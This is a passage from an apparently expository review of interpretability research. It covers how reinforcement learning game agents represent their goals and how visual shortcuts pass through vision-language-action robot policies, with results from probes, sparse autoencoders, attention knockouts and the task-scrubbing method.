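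Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested the maze network on a few mazes they built. In one without cheese, the network gave "up" a probability of more than 80 per cent. To test whether it simply preferred going up, they built another maze in which the mouse could go up but had to go left to get closer to the corner. The network gave "left" a probability of 96 per cent. This rules out a fixed preference for "up" in that maze, much as the permeable wall in CoinRun distinguished a preference for a direction from a preference for a place.

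They also considered whether the corner might be a stopping point on the way to the cheese. If so, a mouse already in the corner should head for the cheese. In their test, a straight path led left from the corner towards the cheese, but the mouse chose "left" with less than 10 per cent probability and "down" with about 51 per cent. These are single mazes, so they illustrate the agent's behaviour but don't establish how common it is.

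Trim and Grayston found channels in the network's first layer that responded to walls, paths and corners, but none that clearly picked out the mouse or the cheese. They then grouped places in the image that had similar values across all 64 first-layer channels, which separated the mouse and the cheese from their surroundings. Searching for channels by eye can therefore miss information that is present in a combination of channels but not visible in any single one.

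The method stopped working in the layer that contains channel 55, where automatic grouping produced one large class for most places and a separate class for each of many others. The researchers couldn't tell what the groups meant.

### An agent with four targets

The maze has one kind of object to find, so a channel can specialise in it. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* finds a different arrangement in an agent trained on Heist, a game with three keys and a gem. That agent's network is smaller, with five convolutional layers, and had trained for about 800 million steps.

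The author placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same T-shaped maze and recorded the channels' average activations as the agent approached. The same channels were active for every object, at different levels. During an episode, their averages rose and fell almost in parallel, with mean correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next. So this agent doesn't have separate "blue key" and "gem" channels, though the maze results might suggest it does.

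Because the level of activation seemed to identify the target, the author added the same number to every activation in a layer. In a maze with four arms and no locks, the unedited agent still tended to take the blue key first. Adding 4.8 to a late convolutional layer made it take the green key first in 94 per cent of runs, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52 per cent. The agent could still navigate in all these conditions.

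The level seems to matter because the channels mark areas the agent still has to visit with strongly negative activations, which rise towards zero once the agent has collected the object there. Adding a positive number therefore makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This explanation doesn't account for the red key, which the agent pursued when the activations became more negative.

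A more targeted test zeroed the activations in three of the four arms. The agent then always went to the remaining arm, although the paths to the others were still open. It avoided the zeroed arms regardless of which objects they contained. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, so this result is better evidence than one from an edit that requires unusual values.

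Linear probes suggest that the network identifies its target before it selects its next move. A probe on the third convolutional layer identified the current target with 99.3 per cent accuracy. Probes for the next move were most accurate on the second dense layer, at 67.3 per cent. Most of the results come from one saved version of one network, and the details of individual channels changed during training.

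Retargeting an agent as in the maze experiment isn't possible in every game. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an agent that plans internally by searching both forwards from its current situation and backwards from the goal. The rules of its environment make it infeasible to give the agent a new target.

### Sparse autoencoders in game agents

The Heist author also checked whether separate goal features were present but hidden. Features can be hidden because, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes, a network represents more quantities than a layer has activations, so each activation mixes several quantities and each quantity is spread over several activations.

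A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing by converting a layer's activations, h, into a longer list of features, z, and then reconstructing the activations from that list. Training typically minimises

‖ĥ − h‖² + β‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises the total activity of the features, so most features are zero at any moment. If each feature follows one quantity, such as the presence of a blue key, a few active features are enough to describe the situation.

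In the Heist study, the autoencoders had four times as many features as the layer had channels. When their reconstructions replaced the original activations, the agent performed as well as before. But a single feature could still redirect the agent to different objects depending on its value, as the original channels could, so the features didn't divide up by object. This supports the claim that the network shares its channels between goals, though most of these redirections needed values far above the normal range.

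*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* adds a third term to the training objective, which rewards features that predict the agent's scores for its possible actions. This should favour features that matter for behaviour over those that only help reconstruct the activations. But the prediction is still a correlation, so showing that the agent uses a feature requires an edit like those in the maze network.

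DuPlessie, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, applied a sparse autoencoder to the last hidden layer of a DQN agent that plays Ms. Pacman. The autoencoder turned 512 activations into 2,048 features, of which only 50 could be active at once. About 80 per cent of the features were never active in 1,000 games. One of the others was active when the character was moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it made the agent less likely to turn back.

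Another feature was active while the character was losing its last life. It pushed the agent towards moving up and to the right, although the game ignores the controls at that point, so the action can't affect the score. A recognisable feature that changes the network's output may therefore be unrelated to earning reward. In a follow-up, *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie reports fewer interpretable features and more inactive ones than the author had expected from earlier work on language models.

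## How visual shortcuts pass through robot policies

Policies trained on the same misleading demonstrations can take the shortcut at completely different rates, so the data can't fully explain the behavior. To look for other causes, researchers have blocked or edited the signals that pass between images, instructions and movements inside vision-language-action models (VLAs).

### Same demonstrations, different shortcut rates

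Gerigk and colleagues trained several vision-language-action models (VLAs) on two LIBERO tasks in which the arm picks up a bowl, from a different place in each task. Each task had its own camera angle in training, and they swapped the angles in the crossed tests. They counted an attempt as a shortcut if the gripper was closer to the wrong bowl position than to the right one when it first closed.

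When the angles differed most, π0 took the shortcut in 99 per cent of crossed tests. SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA, never took it, but succeeded in only 10 per cent of these tests, compared with 62 per cent when angle and instruction matched as in training. In the other crossed tests, either its gripper closed nearer the correct bowl and the arm then failed, or the gripper never closed.

Gerigk and colleagues replaced SmolVLA's backbone, its pretrained vision-language model, with three others and kept the rest of the design. The version with PaliGemma, which π0 also uses as its backbone, was the most prone to the shortcut. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average benchmark scores, but the policy built on it had a high shortcut rate and a low success rate.

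Pretraining on robot actions also affects whether a policy takes the shortcut. In a second simulator, a robot had to put a cube on a left or a right mat, and the background was brown for one task and white for the other. The ordinary SmolVLA never took the shortcut in the crossed tests, while a version with the same backbone but no pretraining of the part that produces actions took it in all of them.

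A policy that resists one visual cue may still follow a stronger one. In a test on a real robot, a cup's colour predicted whether it belonged on the left or the right. SmolVLA with an older backbone followed the colour in 17.5 per cent of crossed tests. When a blue towel in the background also accompanied one of the tasks, the rate rose to 100 per cent. With the same change, the rate for the ordinary SmolVLA rose from 0 to 27.5 per cent. Each figure comes from one training run and 40 crossed attempts.

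*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) also reports that reliance on a shortcut depends on the training recipe. When a visual tag predicted the task during fine-tuning, one recipe produced a policy that ignored the tag, while another produced a policy that failed in two fifths of its episodes when the tag and the instruction conflicted.

### The action margin

Gerigk and colleagues also wanted to estimate a policy's tendency to take the shortcut without running the robot. They gave the policy a training image from one task with the instruction from the other, and recorded the activations it uses to compute its movements. A VLA processes its input as tokens, such as image patches and pieces of words, each represented by a list of numbers. Other tokens stand for the actions. Let h be the average of the action tokens' activations in the last layer, after normalisation.

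The researchers compared h with two reference points, both averages over matching pairs from training. One, c_task, comes from the pair with the same instruction, and the other, c_cue, from the pair with the same visual cue. The action margin is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

The value of m lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means the activations are closer to those for the task that matches the cue. Suppose there are only two activations, with c_task = (0, 0), c_cue = (4, 0) and h = (4, 3). Then h is 5 from c_task and 3 from c_cue, and those two points are 4 apart, so m = (5 − 3) / 4 = 0.5, which predicts a shortcut.

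Seven models, each trained with three different gaps between the camera angles, gave 21 combinations. Across these, the action margin and the shortcut rate had a Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, of 0.83. If there were no ties, this would mean that the two measures ranked more than 90% of pairs of combinations in the same order.

This is a correlation, and it is not very surprising, because the last layer's activations largely determine the first movement. The 21 cases are also not independent, since each model appears three times. The margin is still useful for comparing policies with little effort, but only if the designer already knows which cue to cross with the instruction.

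### Blocking attention one layer at a time

Gerigk and colleagues used an intervention called attention knockout to find out where the cue enters. In each layer, an action token takes in a weighted average of information from other tokens. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the image, 0.3 for the instruction and 0.1 for other action tokens. Blocking the image sets its weight to zero and rescales the others to 0.75 and 0.25, so they again add up to 1.

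The researchers blocked one source in one layer, let the rest of the network run as usual, and calculated

Δm = m(full network) − m(with the source blocked).

If m falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when the action tokens can't read the image in one layer, Δm is 0.4, which means the image was pushing the action towards the cue in that layer. A negative Δm means the source was pushing the action towards the instructed task. The researchers measured Δm for each layer and source, and averaged the results over ten frames from the start of the trajectories.

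In all three models examined (π0, SmolVLA, and SmolVLA with the older backbone), the image pushed the action towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA's later layers, information from the instruction strongly pushed the action back towards the right task. In the other two models, which were more prone to the shortcut, this correction was weak or even pushed in the wrong direction.

The knockouts show that these connections affect the action margin, but the researchers didn't run the robot with them blocked. In π0, blocking the image may also block some information about the instruction, because image tokens can attend to the instruction before action tokens attend to the image.

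### Task scrubbing

These results suggested making the visual cue harder to use during training. Gerigk and colleagues' method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the average of the image tokens, before those tokens mix with the words. The training objective is

L = L_action + w L_task,

where L_action is the usual imitation loss, L_task is the classifier's error and w sets its weight. The classifier learns to reduce L_task. A step called gradient reversal flips the sign of the training signal as it passes from the classifier into the image-processing layers, so those layers change in whatever way makes the classifier worse. If they are normally frozen, the method adds a small trainable part to them.

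The table gives results for the two LIBERO tasks with the largest difference in camera angle, in per cent, without and with scrubbing.

| Policy | Shortcut rate | Success in crossed tests | Success with training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA, older backbone | 45 → 0 | 4 → 64 | 37 → 66 |
| SmolVLA, no action pretraining | 17 → 0 | 4 → 64 | 34 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
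| π0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, which hides a failed run for π0.5. Scrubbing worked in two runs, but in the third the policy still took the shortcut about 90 per cent of the time. π0.5 also did worse on the training pairs, and in the cube task its success on them dropped from 97 to 57 per cent, while its shortcut rate fell only from 100 to 39 per cent. On the real robot, with both the cup colour and the towel as cues, scrubbing raised crossed success from 0 to 100 per cent for SmolVLA with the older backbone.

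Scrubbing doesn't remove the cue from the network. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below during training, but linear probes trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image tokens. Gerigk and colleagues argue that the visual representation of the task keeps changing during training, so the policy comes to rely on the instruction, which is a steadier signal.

As evidence, they measured how far the action activations move towards the other task when only the instruction changes (S_L) and when only the visual cue changes (S_V). The language share is

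|S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|).

If changing the instruction moves the activations by 3 and changing the cue moves them by 1, the instruction's share of the total movement is 0.75. This share rose sharply during training only when training included scrubbing.

However, a high language share is not enough to prevent the shortcut. When the researchers instead penalised attention from the action tokens to the image, the language share exceeded 90 per cent in every model they tested, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68 per cent of crossed tests and π0.5 in 79 per cent. The rise in language share is therefore consistent with the proposed explanation but does not prove it.

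The method also needs task labels. As with spectral decoupling, the researchers tuned it on the test condition, choosing w separately for each model and setting. Gerigk and colleagues say choosing w from ordinary tests alone is an open problem. Each of their experiments involved only two tasks.

### Instructions that lead to the wrong place

Making a policy depend more on language doesn't help if the instruction triggers a movement to a remembered place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found this in the π family. When the researchers asked for a different object in a familiar scene, π0 and usually π0.5 went to where that object had been in training, even though it was now elsewhere. Three other VLAs went to the place for the scene's original task. One was SmolVLA, which had never taken the camera shortcut in Gerigk and colleagues' LIBERO tests, so resistance to one shortcut doesn't guarantee resistance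 to another.

The instruction can influence π0.5's actions by two routes. Action tokens can attend to the instruction directly, or to image tokens that already carry information about the object's name. The researchers blocked each route in turn and ran the policy in 200 episodes with moved objects. The unmodified policy reached the requested object 29 times. Blocking the image tokens from attending to the instruction reduced this to 0, and blocking the action tokens from doing so raised it to 64. The route through the image tokens therefore helped the arm find the object, while the direct route often drew it back to the object's old position.

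In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route, so ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the conflict. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *VLA-Trace* using a different measure. In LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, π0.5 still succeeded about 96 per cent of the time when the direct route was blocked. Blocking the exchange between image and words reduced its success rate to 11.5 per cent. OpenVLA, by contrast, failed every test when its action tokens couldn't access the text. That text includes fixed wording as well as the instruction, so the result doesn't show how much the failure was due to losing the instruction itself.

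*Seeing Is Not Reaching* turns the two blocks into a correction that needs no retraining. π0.5 generates a movement by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps. Let v be the usual adjustment, v_g the part that disappears when the main camera's image tokens can't read the object names, and v_d the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked. The corrected adjustment is

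v + a v_g − v_d,

where a sets how much to amplify the route through the image. In LIBERO-PRO's tests with swapped objects, this raised success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent.

### Instructions that policies encode but don't follow

Robot policies can fail to follow an instruction even when they retain information about it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked four policies for a different object in familiar LIBERO-Object scenes. The arm went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of attempts, depending on the policy. Yet linear probes could accurately identify the newly requested object from the policies' activations. Changing the instruction is an intervention on the input, but the probes are correlational and show only that the information is present.

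Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, also found that a policy can encode an instruction without following it. Their probes identified the type of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy, but when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. With an empty instruction, it still succeeded in 31.6 per cent of attempts in LIBERO-Object, where the scene shows which task to do, but in only 5.8 per cent in LIBERO-Goal.

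Grant and colleagues also recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them while it faced a different scene and instruction. They replaced the action tokens' activations in two layers of the action expert, the part of π0.5 that produces movements. Excluding near-ties, the resulting actions were closer to the recorded task's in 99.6 per cent of comparisons. In tests with a real robot arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials.

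They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates. But the two layers are the last in π0.5's action expert, so replacing their activations is close to replacing the movement command itself. Without the inserted activations, the same policy went to the moved object. The experiment shows that these late activations specify a movement to a particular place, but not that the policy normally ignores where the object is.

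A more informative edit changed activations at the positions of the instruction in the vision-language part of the network. With no instruction given, this edit restored the choice of task in four of the five VLAs tested, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. This is causal evidence that the choice of task depends on the vision-language part. Models also differ in where sensitivity to language arises during action generation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) copied activations between runs with different instructions and found this sensitivity mainly in early layers of GR00T N1.7, but in both the earliest and some later layers of π0.5.

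### Features for memorised episodes

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have also tried on game agents, can show what kinds of features a robot policy contains. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) applied them to π0.5 and OpenVLA in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. They called a feature general if it responded to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many episodes, and memorised if it stayed active for long stretches in one episode or a few similar ones.

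The researchers labelled 30 features by hand and fitted a logistic regression to four statistics: how often a feature switches on in an episode, how many episodes it appears in, how strong it gets and how long it stays on. The regression classified 98.4 per cent of the features in one layer of π0.5 as memorised after fine-tuning on LIBERO, and 94.9 per cent after fine-tuning on the more varied DROID dataset.

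These percentages are correlational and count features without measuring their influence on actions. They may also overstate memorisation. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that their method misclassifies some features that are general but rare. For example, a feature that detects butter in any scene would appear in few LIBERO episodes.

Researchers tested two general features by adding them to the policy's activations while the robot worked. One was normally active when the gripper was above an object, just before a grasp. Adding it made the arm hover there without picking anything up. The other was normally active while the arm carried an object, and adding it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. Adding memorised features had mixed effects, sometimes pushing the arm in one direction and sometimes appearing to replay a memorised movement. The causal evidence is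 therefore better for the few general features than for the many memorised ones.

### Features linked to events

A feature can correlate with failure without affecting what the robot does. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) found an OpenVLA feature that was active while the arm stayed nearly still beside an object. Of the 30 episodes where it was most active, 29 were failures. The researchers didn't test whether editing the feature changed the robot's behavior, so it might only register that the robot was stuck.

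In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used events to choose which features to test. They identified key moments from changes in the gripper's path, grouped similar moments, and looked for features that switched on, switched off or briefly peaked at those times. They then ran the policy with one feature at a time set to zero.

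In OpenVLA, removing a top-ranked feature lowered success by 19.2 percentage points on average, while removing random features had almost no effect. Removing features chosen for their high average activity lowered success by less than 5 points, so the timing of a feature's activity helped to identify the features that affected success. In π0.5's backbone, removing top-ranked features lowered average success by no more than 3 points under any ranking. In π0.5's action expert, removing a top-ranked feature usually reduced success to almost zero, whichever ranking the researchers used.

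Jin and colleagues also removed features they had selected for particular tasks and measured success on those tasks and on others. In both OpenVLA and π0.5's action expert, success fell by nearly the same amount on both sets of tasks. Many of these features therefore seem to support movements that the tasks share, rather than the choice between tasks, which camera and background shortcuts disrupt.
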